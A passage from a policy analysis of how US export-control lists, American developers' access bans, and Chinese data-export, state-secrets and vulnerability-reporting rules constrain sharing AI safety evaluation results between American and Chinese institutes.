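Reporting software flaws raises a similar difficulty. The note on vulnerability disclosure removes know-how from the control entry for intrusion software, but that know-how remains subject to the EAR. If the manufacturer of a flawed router is on the Entity List, the sender may need a licence to give it the same explanation that could go freely to an unlisted competitor. In August 2020, BIS replaced a temporary licence for Huawei with a narrower permanent authorisation that allows people to tell the company about security flaws in its own equipment (Federal Register, 2020). The authorisation applies only to Huawei and its affiliates, but it shows that BIS can write a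 safety exception into an Entity List entry.

### The Chinese AI organisations on the list

The main listings of AI organisations fall into three periods, and Washington's stated reasons have changed over time.

| Date | Organisation | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek | Involvement in repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
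| January 2025 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and its subsidiaries | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Developing AI that supports China's military modernisation |
| November 2026 | Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Risk of diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users |

According to International Trade Insights, BIS announced the listing of 28 Chinese entities on 7 October 2019, including government offices, security bureaus and the companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. SenseTime and Megvii were best known for facial recognition and iFlytek for speech recognition. The listing covers whatever the three companies make now, including their language models, although they were not listed for building dangerous general-purpose models, which barely existed in 2019.

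BAAI is the most awkward case for an exchange on AI safety. It is a non-profit research institute and a member of CnAISDA, and in March 2024 it hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI development. Its listing took effect on 28 March 2025, according to BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025).

CnAISDA's other prominent members, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, are not known to be on the Entity List themselves, though any sender would have to check the current list. An American tester could therefore send unpublished EAR99 material to Shanghai AI Laboratory but would need a licence to send it to all of CnAISDA's members. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed language models with SenseTime, so the tester would need some assurance that the laboratory would not pass the material on to a listed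 partner.

DeepSeek, perhaps the Chinese AI developer best known abroad, is not on the list, although the committee has approved adding it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The Trump administration then held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The approval does not create a licence requirement until BIS publishes an entry, so until then an American tester can treat DeepSeek like any other Chinese company under the ordinary rules. Those rules still restrict dealings with military and military-intelligence users, and the official's allegation is a reason to check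 them carefully.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended 50 per cent rule

A US entity listing does not extend to a parent company unless the entry says so. BIS listed Apex and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk that they would divert advanced computing equipment, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Apex's parent, Alibaba, develops the Qwen family of models, many of them open-weight. Alibaba's model developers can therefore receive the same material as they could before Apex was listed.

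A listing covers an organisation's branches and operating divisions, because they are part of the same legal entity, but not its legally separate subsidiaries or sister companies. BIS advises anyone sending items to an unlisted affiliate to make sure that the items will not end up with the listed organisation. An affiliate that acts as a front for a listed organisation is probably breaking the law itself.

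In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the licence requirements to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed organisations, so a start-up would be covered if one listed firm owned 30 per cent of it and another owned 25 per cent. An American tester would have to check the shareholders of every Chinese company in an exchange, and the owners of those shareholders, before sending unpublished technology or software.

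The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two governments. China had put 16 US entities on its own export control list in April 2025, barring exports of dual-use items to them. It took a matching step in November 2026 by suspending those measures for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

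If an exchange began in December 2026, the set of restricted companies could therefore change by mid-January. Universities and state institutes with no corporate shareholders would be less exposed to that change than commercial developers.

### The Pentagon and Treasury lists

These lists have different legal effects, although news reports often call them all "blacklists". The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021, contains companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the robot maker Unitree and others, according to *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and the total is now 188 entities, according to *Pentagon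 blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026).

The main legal effect of the 1260H list is that the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed firms. Legal experts whom Liu cites also expect listing to damage companies' reputations and possibly lead to limits on American investment. Listing does not create an export licence requirement, so CAISI could send Alibaba an unpublished EAR99 method for testing Qwen without a licence. An American laboratory with defence contracts might still hesitate because of how the contact would look.

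Alibaba has contested its designation in court. In October 2026, a federal judge in California ruled in its favour on related lobbying limits and blocked part of the Pentagon's ban, according to *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The company remained on the list.

The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is far more severe than the Entity List. It names people and organisations whose assets the United States has frozen, and Americans generally may not deal with them at all without a licence. Harvard's *Program and Events FAQ* (2025) contrasts this with the Entity List, which restricts only items subject to the EAR. A separate Treasury list bars Americans from investing in the securities of certain Chinese companies, including SenseTime and Megvii. Being on that list does not make a company an SDN or restrict research contacts.

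| List | Sending unpublished test material | Receiving results | AI organisations on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Licence needed if the material is technology or software covered by the recipient's entry; BIS usually refuses | Allowed | Z.ai, BAAI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek |
| 1260H list (Pentagon) | No additional restriction | Allowed | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent |
| SDN list (Treasury) | Generally prohibited | Generally prohibited | None of the organisations above |

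### Could an exchange use the standards exemption?

Even listed organisations can receive some unpublished technology through one route, which grew out of the Huawei listing. In August 2019 BIS warned in its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities* (2019) that Americans needed a licence to share unpublished technology with a listed company in a closed working group, a private committee meeting or a restricted document folder. The warning covered technical standards bodies, in which Huawei was very active.

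BIS (2024) later acknowledged that some American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed firms took part, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS came to regard this as a security problem in itself, since other countries would write the standards without American input. It withdrew its earlier opinion in June 2020, when it introduced a limited exemption for Huawei. In 2022 it extended the exemption to many other listed organisations, and in July 2024 it removed qualifying standards work from the EAR.

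The current text, in section 734.10, sets two conditions. The technology or software must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in certain categories of cryptography. The activity must also concern a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. The broad definition of a standard includes any document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes, for common and repeated use. Participants may develop, interpret or apply the standard and test whether products conform to it.

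An evaluation protocol could plausibly meet this definition. If CAISI and BAAI agreed to write a public protocol for measuring how well models like GLM-5.2 exploit software flaws, CAISI could share EAR99 agent code with BAAI so that both could try out the protocol. It might also be able to share private test questions, because the rule requires the parties to publish the standard but not everything they use to apply it.

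The rule's history gives this reading some support. One commenter asked BIS to cover "plugfests", confidential sessions at which competing companies test unreleased products against each other. BIS said it agreed with most of the comments in that group and widened the exemption to cover activities that follow a standard's publication. But BIS did not mention plugfests in its reply, and none of the rule's examples concern AI evaluations. An American party would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion first.

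The exemption would not help with the most sensitive material. Unpublished answers on how to produce a listed toxin, know-how for building exploits, and tools that generate intrusion software all fall under stricter control categories. The restriction on helping military-intelligence users also remains.

The exemption would not support a general warning system either. Commenters asked BIS to cover information sharing about emerging issues, and one complained of losing time-sensitive reports on cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, but the final definition still requires a link to a standard. CAISI and BAAI could use the exemption to develop a common test, but probably not to send each other unpublished technical details of a new incident unrelated to that test.

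### Bans by American developers

The largest American AI developers refuse to serve customers in China, whether or not those customers are on a government list. OpenAI leaves China off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking traffic from there to its API, which lets outside software use its models. Google does not offer its Gemini API in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate.

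Anthropic justified its ownership test by saying that Chinese law can oblige companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that companies under Chinese control could use its models to support military work or to train competing models through distillation. The test resembles the suspended Affiliates Rule but excludes far more organisations, because it depends on where the owner is based rather than whether the owner is on a US list. A Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company could lose access to Claude, Anthropic's model, but still be allowed to buy most American software.

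An unlisted Chinese institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore has no ordinary way to buy access to the strongest closed American models from their developers. Concordia AI's monitoring platform includes American models, so some testing does happen. But a tester who gets round the restrictions risks losing the account partway through a study and cannot expect the developer to confirm settings or explain odd results. Developers' terms also generally forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so an evaluator who wants to measure a model's full capabilities needs the developer's permission even where the service is available.

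Developers' own bans are easier to change than the government lists, because each developer can make exceptions to its policy. For example, OpenAI could give a named Chinese institute supervised access to one US-hosted model for one test. But if the institute were on the Entity List, then on a strict reading of the export rules, any answer from the model that contained unpublished technology could need a licence, even if the technology was EAR99.

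### When organisations restrict more than the law requires

The details of these lists are hard for non-lawyers to follow, and mistakes can carry criminal penalties. Organisations therefore sometimes exclude people they could legally work with. One commenter told BIS that, unless it broadened the exemption for standards work, lawyers at the commenter's organisation would probably forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present.

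In May 2019, soon after the Huawei listing, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American engineering society that publishes many leading computing journals, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers because it was concerned that unpublished manuscripts might count as controlled technology. Chinese researchers protested, and at least one prominent professor resigned from IEEE editorial boards. Within days the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to publishing, and in early June IEEE allowed Huawei employees to review and edit again.

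A similar dispute broke out in March 2026 over NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Its new handbook stated that the conference could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool that covered far more than the SDN list. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the policy effectively excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found Megvii and CloudWalk, another Chinese AI company, in the same database.

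*China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the organisers of politicising academic work. The association and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and withdrew funding for Chinese scientists who wanted to attend. NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March, four days after the apparent ban came to light. It apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond what the law required (NeurIPS, 2026). The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and people or institutions that represent or are affiliated with them. The conference still treats peer review as a "service" that it may not provide to an SDN.

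Both organisations corrected themselves within about a week, so neither episode did lasting legal harm to scientific exchange. The damage to trust at NeurIPS lasted longer. In April, The Wire China reported continuing fallout and said that some Chinese scientists had declined invitations to help oversee the review of papers. Both disputes also concerned papers meant for publication, which the EAR treat leniently. Lawyers for the organiser of a workshop on private test sets would have much stronger reasons for concern.

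### Washington's reasons and Beijing's objections

Washington says the lists are meant to keep American technology out of military programmes, repression and chip smuggling. Beijing says the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian urging Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology. The ministry objected to the 1260H list in similar terms. Alibaba calls the Apex listing mistaken and denies that Apex ever transferred restricted chips.

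Outsiders can rarely judge who is right about a particular organisation, because BIS usually publishes only a sentence or two of reasons and does not release the evidence. The committee can also list a company over a risk of future conduct, which the company cannot easily disprove. Still, Washington's concern about military use does not depend on whether an institute also does good safety research. BAAI could do both military work and safety research, and American agent software for cyber tests could be useful for either.

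The delay over DeepSeek suggests that diplomacy, as well as security, influences the timing of listings. A professor told Global Times that the reported pause was a positive signal for US-China relations. For an American tester, this means that DeepSeek's status could change with little warning and for reasons unrelated to its models or safety work. The restrictions on Apex took effect when the rule went on public inspection on 23 November 2026, two days before its formal publication, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

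## China's rules on sending data abroad

An exchange of evaluation results must also comply with Chinese law. Unlike the US export controls, China's data rules depend mainly on how sensitive the data are to the state and how many people they identify. A Chinese institute that has tested GLM-5.2 can usually send its aggregate scores abroad without seeking approval. To send transcripts, it may have to file a contract with the regulator or pass a government security assessment. Separate laws on state secrets and technology exports can still block data that meet these requirements.

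### Three laws and their enforcers

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, regulates networks and the organisations that run them. The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law in November 2021. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* (2026) describes the three as the core of Chinese law on cyberspace and data.

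Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as energy, telecoms and banking networks. They must store personal information and important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University think tank. Article 31 of the Data Security Law provides for controls on exporting important data held by everyone else, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). The Personal Information Protection Law sets out the permitted ways to export data about identifiable people. A research institute that tests AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, so the other two laws matter most to it.

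Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised fines and extended the law's reach outside China, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). A new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research and for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision of AI. The article contains no rule on sharing assessment results with foreigners.

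The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates enforcement and runs the security assessments. Ministries supervise data in their own sectors, and the police and state security authorities have powers of their own. It is not obvious which ministry is responsible for AI test records. The industry ministry is one candidate, since it oversees CAICT. The science ministry is another. *科学数据跨境流动治理的现状、思考与展望*, a paper by Wang, Zhou, Shen and colleagues from that ministry's evaluation centre, points out that the official definition of "scientific data" includes data that researchers obtain by testing.

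### The steps before data leave China

The sender first has to classify the data as core, important or ordinary. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so even a one-line score counts. Core data concern national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, major public interests and similar matters, and face the strictest controls. Important data could harm national security or the public interest if leaked. All other data are ordinary and may leave China freely if they contain no personal information. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May Guidance* (2025) summarises the guidance in which the CAC confirmed this.

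The sender then counts the people whose personal information it is exporting. The count starts on 1 January each year and covers all of the institution's exports, so even a small dataset can put it over a limit if it has already exported data on many people that year. The limits are much lower for "sensitive" personal information, such as health records, bank details and biometric data. The table gives the thresholds for senders that are not critical infrastructure operators, based on Hao's (2024) translation, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*.

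| What the data contain | What the sender needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Other personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Other personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
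| Other personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |
| No personal information or important data | None of these |

For a security assessment, the sender examines the risks itself and then applies to the national regulator through the CAC's provincial office. Approval lasts three years. The standard contract is a CAC template that the sender signs with the foreign recipient and files with the provincial office. For certification, a CAC-accredited agency checks how the sender protects personal information.

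CAISI, as a US government agency, would be unlikely to sign the standard contract, because Chinese law governs it and the foreign recipient has to accept the CAC's supervision of how it carries out the contract. Certification doesn't require this contract, but the recipient would still have to make binding promises about how it handles the data.

### The March 2024 provisions

The CAC set the current thresholds on 22 March 2024, in the provisions that Hao translates. Under its 2022 assessment measures, an institution needed a security assessment once it had exported personal information on 100,000 people since January of the previous year. The new provisions raised that limit to 1 million people and count only from January of the current year.

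Article 3 of the provisions exempts data collected or generated in activities such as international trade, manufacturing and "academic cooperation" from the assessment, the contract and the certification, provided the data contain no personal information or important data. Data without either would not have needed any of the three procedures anyway, so the article gives researchers written reassurance but no additional freedom. An institute could show it to a nervous compliance officer before sending scores abroad, but could not use it to send users' conversations.

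Article 2 is more useful. It requires organisations to identify and declare important data under the relevant rules, but they need not apply for the security assessment required for important data unless the relevant department or region has told them that their data are important or has publicly designated the data as such. An institute that has received no notice and finds nothing relevant in the published lists can therefore treat its test records as ordinary data when exporting them.

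Two smaller exemptions could also help an exchange. Under Article 4, personal information from abroad can be sent back out after processing in China, as long as nobody has added Chinese personal information or important data. If an American laboratory lawfully sent its users' transcripts to Shanghai for grading, the graders could return them without a Chinese export procedure. Article 5 exempts personal information that someone must send abroad in an emergency to protect a person's life, health or property. This could cover the names of victims in an incident notice, but it does not cover important data.

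### Whether a catalogue names AI models or test results

No published national catalogue is known to name AI models, training data or evaluation results as important data. A recommended national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, lists general factors for identifying important data. In June 2026 the government announced further national standards for industries such as manufacturing, telecoms, cars and pharmaceuticals. The summary in MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) does not mention a standard for AI.

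China's 2024 provisions allow free-trade zones to draw up "negative lists" of data that need an export procedure. Data in a covered field that is not on the list can be exported without one. Beijing extended its list to the whole city in May 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). The list, the Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, has a chapter on AI training data with two entries for important data.

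One entry covers high-value, sensitive data that a company collects or produces during research and design and that affect the industry's competitiveness. Its examples include algorithm source code, "foundation model data" and "test data". The other entry covers text, images and audio whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, social stability or public health, among other things. A transcript containing a working protocol for a dangerous virus would fit that description well.

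The notes to the chapter suggest that evaluation results are not covered, although the words "test data" seem to cover them when read alone. The notes limit the chapter to training data that AI companies export, and define training data as input samples for training a model. A transcript of a finished model's answers is not obviously an input sample, but a developer could use it as one. The phrase "foundation model data" is also unclear. Beijing-based Z.ai publishes its weights openly, which suggests that the authorities do not apply the entry to weights that a developer chooses to release.

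An annex to the management measures for Beijing's list covers somewhat more data. For fields where the responsible ministry has set no criteria, it suggests treating AI training data, source code, key components and control programs as important if they could affect national security or the public interest. It also mentions data from virus research and biological laboratories, but not AI evaluation results. The measures also refer to ministry standards that have circulated only within an industry, so a foreign tester cannot be sure of seeing every relevant catalogue.

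Beijing's list does not bind institutions registered elsewhere. Shanghai AI Laboratory would consult Shanghai's 2025 negative list for data exports (*数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*), under which the national rules apply to any field the list does not cover.

### Sending 10,000 transcripts

Suppose the Chinese institute runs a chatbot based on GLM-5.2 to study how real users try to get round its safeguards. The institute wants to send CAISI 10,000 transcripts, which identify 2,000 people and include an illness or bank details for 300 of them.

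The institute first checks whether the transcripts contain important data. If no authority has notified it that they do and no published list covers them, it need not seek a security assessment on that ground. The risk that transcripts count as important data is higher when the chatbot gave a user a working attack or a dangerous biological method. CAISI would most want to see those transcripts, so the institute might separate them from the rest and ask the regulator about them.

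The institute next has to count people rather than transcripts. The 300 people whose sensitive information is included are far below the limit of 10,000, but even one such person triggers the requirement for a standard contract or certification. If the institute removes everything about those 300, the other 1,700 fall under the exemption for fewer than 100,000 people, assuming it has exported little else that year. It still has to inform the users, obtain any consent the law requires and assess the effect on their privacy. Asking for consent after the study has ended could be difficult.

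If even one user had pasted in a hospital spreadsheet with the names and diagnoses of 12,000 patients, the dataset would need a full security assessment because it would contain sensitive information on more than 10,000 people. The institute therefore has to search all the transcripts before it knows which procedure applies.

Anonymising the records is another option. Chinese law does not treat information as personal once nobody can identify the individual or reverse the process. Deleting names may not be enough, since a conversation about a rare disease in a small town can still identify the speaker. If the anonymisation is thorough, the thresholds for exporting personal information no longer apply. The US rule on bulk data, by contrast, makes no exception for anonymised records.

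A Beijing AI company might try to use the city's list instead of the national rules. For text used in model training or product testing, the list requires a contract or certification only once the data includes sensitive information about 10,000 people, and an assessment only once it includes such information about 100,000. The company would file with its district, and the district and the city would each have 10 working days to review the filing. To qualify, the company would have to argue that its transcripts count as training data. That argument would also bring the transcripts under the chapter that names test data as important, which could leave the company worse off than under the national rules.

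The institute can avoid most of these problems by sending only aggregate scores. A statement that users bypassed the safeguards in 8% of 10,000 conversations identifies nobody and reveals no method. It needs no contract, certification or consent. The regulator could still object to scores from an unreleased model if it saw them as commercially sensitive test data, but that would be hard to argue for an open-weight model like GLM-5.2.

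### Article 36 and the status of CAISI

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The article has no exception for small amounts or harmless content, so even a table of scores needs approval before it goes to the FBI. In serious cases, an organisation that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) and may lose its business licence.

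Lawyers usually discuss the article in connection with foreign lawsuits and investigations. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes it as a blocking statute, a law that stops domestic organisations from complying with foreign legal demands. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) warns that it also binds multinational companies operating in China. The Data Security Law does not define "law enforcement", and Chinese officials commonly use the term for both the police and agencies that inspect and fine companies.

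CAISI probably does not count even on that broad reading, because its testing of American models is voluntary and it cannot fine or prosecute anyone. A Chinese lawyer would still have reason to hesitate, because CAISI shares a parent department with BIS, whose agents investigate export violations. If CAISI gave BIS a transcript showing that a Chinese developer had used smuggled chips, the institute would in effect have supplied evidence to an American investigation. CAISI's work on "adversary" AI makes that worry more plausible.

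The institute could ask CAISI to promise in writing that it will use the data only for testing and will not share them with enforcement agencies. But CAISI might be unable to keep that promise if another agency had a legal right to the records, so prior approval from the Chinese authorities would be safer for the institute. If the two governments agreed on an official channel, they could include that approval in the arrangement.

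Article 36 matters more for incident notices. If an AI agent broke into an American company's systems, the FBI would be one of the natural recipients of a warning. A Chinese developer would need approval before sending its logs directly to the FBI, however urgent the case.

### Assessments in practice

The CAC rejects relatively few applications. By March 2025 it had completed 298 security assessments, 44 of which involved important data, according to Loeb & Loeb. Seven of those 44 (15.9%) failed. The applications contained 509 items of important data, and the CAC approved 325 (63.9%). The approval rate is lower for items than for applications, either because the failed applications contained many items or because the CAC removed items from successful ones. The published figures do not show whether any application concerned AI evaluations.

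Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* (2025), on cross-border data transfer (CBDT), reports that reviews took less than 30 working days on average, compared with the 45 that the rules allow. A six-week wait is tolerable for a joint study that will take months, but far too long for a warning about an attack in progress.

The same law firm found that the CAC had not penalised anyone under the new system by June 2025, but it expected penalties to follow. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. An institute that is unsure whether its data count as important therefore has good reason to keep them in China. Vague rules probably prevent more exchanges than refusals do, since only seven refusals are recorded, but the approval figures cannot confirm this because they omit data that nobody tried to export.

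The car industry is the clearest example of vague rules making data hard to export. *行稳致远* (Duan, Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, explains that earlier rules defined some kinds of important car data by their nature alone, without quantities or business contexts, so companies had no clear way to decide what was covered. Data with little connection to national security fell into these broad categories and became hard to export legally, even for good business reasons. Eight government departments responded in early 2026 with detailed guidelines on which car data count as important and which exports are exempt, but AI evaluators have no equivalent guidelines.

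The CAC responded to the general complaint in guidance issued in April and May 2025. It stressed that the laws impose only "necessary regulation", that ministries were drafting criteria for their own sectors, and that important data can leave China after an assessment. It also promised not to penalise organisations for failing to identify and report important data if no public standard exists and no authority has notified them. An organisation that has been notified has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to continue exporting the data.

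This promise protects an institute that hears nothing from the authorities, but it also gives the institute a reason not to ask whether its transcripts are important data. If the regulator says they are, the institute has to name a person responsible for their security and carry out yearly risk assessments, even if it never sends the transcripts abroad. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that new rules on these assessments took effect in August 2026. An institute can avoid both asking and the extra duties by sending only its scores.

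## China's secrecy, vulnerability-reporting and technology-export rules

Data that pass China's export procedures can still be state secrets. The State Secrets Law has no numerical thresholds like those for personal information, so it can stop a laboratory from releasing even a single sentence. Other rules restrict what testers may tell foreigners about unpatched software flaws, and in October 2026 the government proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. Scores for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 will rarely fall under any of these rules, but a working exploit may fall under several.

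### State secrets and work secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The law defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authority has classified through the legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. Article 13 lists the fields in which secrets can arise, including defence, foreign affairs, the economy, and science and technology. Secrecy normally lasts at most 30 years at the highest of the three levels, 20 at the middle and 10 at the lowest.

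The national secrecy administration decides which kinds of information are secret, usually together with the ministry responsible for the field. Many of the resulting catalogues are not public, so a foreign tester cannot look up whether they mention AI. State bodies and institutions with classification powers apply the catalogues to their own documents, and the head of the institution, or someone the head appoints, is responsible for each decision. An institution without such powers that thinks it has produced a secret must protect the material at once and ask a higher body to decide.

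More detailed rules for science and technology, from 2015, call for classification if a leak could weaken defence or public security, reduce China's scientific competitiveness, hold back long-term development, or harm the country's reputation and foreign relations. They exclude matters that are already public or whose spread nobody could effectively control.

These criteria give little reason to classify GLM-5.2's scores, because anyone can download the model and measure it. But if a state laboratory found that an unreleased model could break into the control software of Chinese power stations, a secrecy officer would have good grounds to classify the result, because it would reveal a weakness in Chinese infrastructure as well as the model's ability.

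The 2024 revision also added a provision on work secrets (Article 64). These are matters that state bodies and institutions produce or obtain while carrying out their functions, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. The law leaves the details to separate measures. An unfinished evaluation could meet this low threshold if disclosing it would embarrass a ministry.

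CAICT is more exposed to this provision than a private developer such as Z.ai, because it works for a ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory's exposure probably depends on the project. Its own research is hard to describe as an official function, but a test it runs at a regulator's request could produce work secrets, even if the test uses the same questions as that research.

### Results that become secret later

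A dangerous-capability evaluation can begin as ordinary research, since nobody knows what the model can do until the test is over. Under the 2015 rules, institutions are to consider classification when they approve a project, when they appraise its results, and when they formally accept the finished work. A laboratory may therefore have sent interim findings to CAISI before reviewers classify the final report, and it cannot get them back.

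The 2024 law also requires institutions to protect data that become state secrets once aggregated or linked. One transcript of a failed attack on a Chinese router reveals little, but several hundred could show which attacks work against which equipment.

Senders also risk prosecution under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, which punishes people who illegally provide state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations. A 2001 Supreme People's Court interpretation defines intelligence to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. A court can convict a sender who should have known that an unmarked document concerned national security. If the court needs to know whether something is a state secret, the secrecy authorities appraise it during the case, after the sender has had to judge this for themselves.

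A Beijing court sentenced the American geologist Xue Feng to eight years in prison in 2010 over the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells. His supporters said the authorities had classified the database only after the purchase.

The Counter-Espionage Law covers an even wider range of material. It previously dealt with stealing or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence. Since a revision took effect in July 2023, Article 4 has also covered "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. The recipient need not be a spy agency, so a civilian body such as CAISI could be the foreign party in a case. The law does not define which data relate to national security, which gives the state security authorities wide discretion. They can inspect electronic devices, impose fines and short detentions for conduct that is not a crime, and in some cases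 stop people from leaving the country.

These provisions still apply only when someone steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides the material. An exchange that the responsible authorities have approved is not espionage. Institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory already publish findings on dangerous capabilities.

Publication gives a laboratory some protection, because the State Secrets Law requires institutions to review information before they make it public. A result that has passed this review is much safer to discuss with foreigners than one the laboratory shares privately. For an unpublished result, the laboratory would want a written decision from its secrecy office and, if the result is sensitive, from the ministry above it as well. CAISI could help by stating in advance exactly which data fields it wants, so the reviewers do not have to clear an open-ended exchange.

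### Software flaws found during a test

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities cover security flaws in hardware and software. The industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. They set different duties for the company that supplies a product and the person who finds a flaw in it.

Under Article 7, a supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry's vulnerability platform within two days. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how far that harm could spread. The platform shares the information with a police notification centre and China's national computer emergency response team. The rules only encourage outside testers to report, so the two-day deadline does not apply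 to them.

The seventh paragraph of Article 9 forbids people who find flaws from giving undisclosed vulnerability information to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's supplier. Suppose the Chinese institute is testing GLM-5.2 and the model finds an unpatched flaw in an American company's browser. Under this rule, the institute could tell that company, but no other foreign organisation or individual until the flaw is disclosed.

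| Recipient | What the Chinese institute may do |
|---|---|
| The American company that makes the browser | Report the flaw so that the company can fix it |
| The Chinese industry ministry's platform | Report it voluntarily |
| CAISI or UK AISI | Share nothing about the flaw while it is undisclosed |
| The public, before a patch exists | Publish only after assessing the need with the maker and reporting to the industry and police ministries |
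| The public, after a patch exists | Publish the flaw together with advice on fixing it |

The institute therefore cannot send CAISI the raw transcript of that test, because it contains details of the flaw. The institute could remove the relevant passages or wait for the patch. It could also report that the model found one previously unknown flaw in a widely used browser, although naming the component might reveal too much. ExploitBench avoids this problem as long as the model uses only the flaws included in the benchmark, which are already patched.

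CAISI can still learn about the flaw indirectly, because the institute may tell the American company and Chinese law does not stop that company from telling CAISI. This helps the company repair its product, but it is a poor way to compare tests, since the company needs the details of the flaw and has no particular use for the prompts and settings that led the model to it.

If CAISI finds a flaw in a Chinese manufacturer's router, US law generally lets it warn the manufacturer. But the manufacturer must then report the flaw to the Chinese government within two days, probably before any fix exists. Before giving a warning, CAISI would therefore have to consider whether American networks use the same router.

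Microsoft argued in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the reporting duty was probably one reason hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the increase could have other causes, such as larger hacking teams. Early reporting also has a legitimate purpose, since it helps a government protect its own networks. Even so, an American agency is unlikely to send a Chinese company details of a serious flaw if it thinks Chinese intelligence might read them first.

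The Chinese government has shown that it wants to hear about important flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a logging program used in much of the world's software, and the company reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud's partnership in its threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Reporting the flaw to the foundation was lawful, but a Chinese institute aware of the case will probably notify the ministry whenever it reports a flaw abroad, even where the rules only encourage it to do so.

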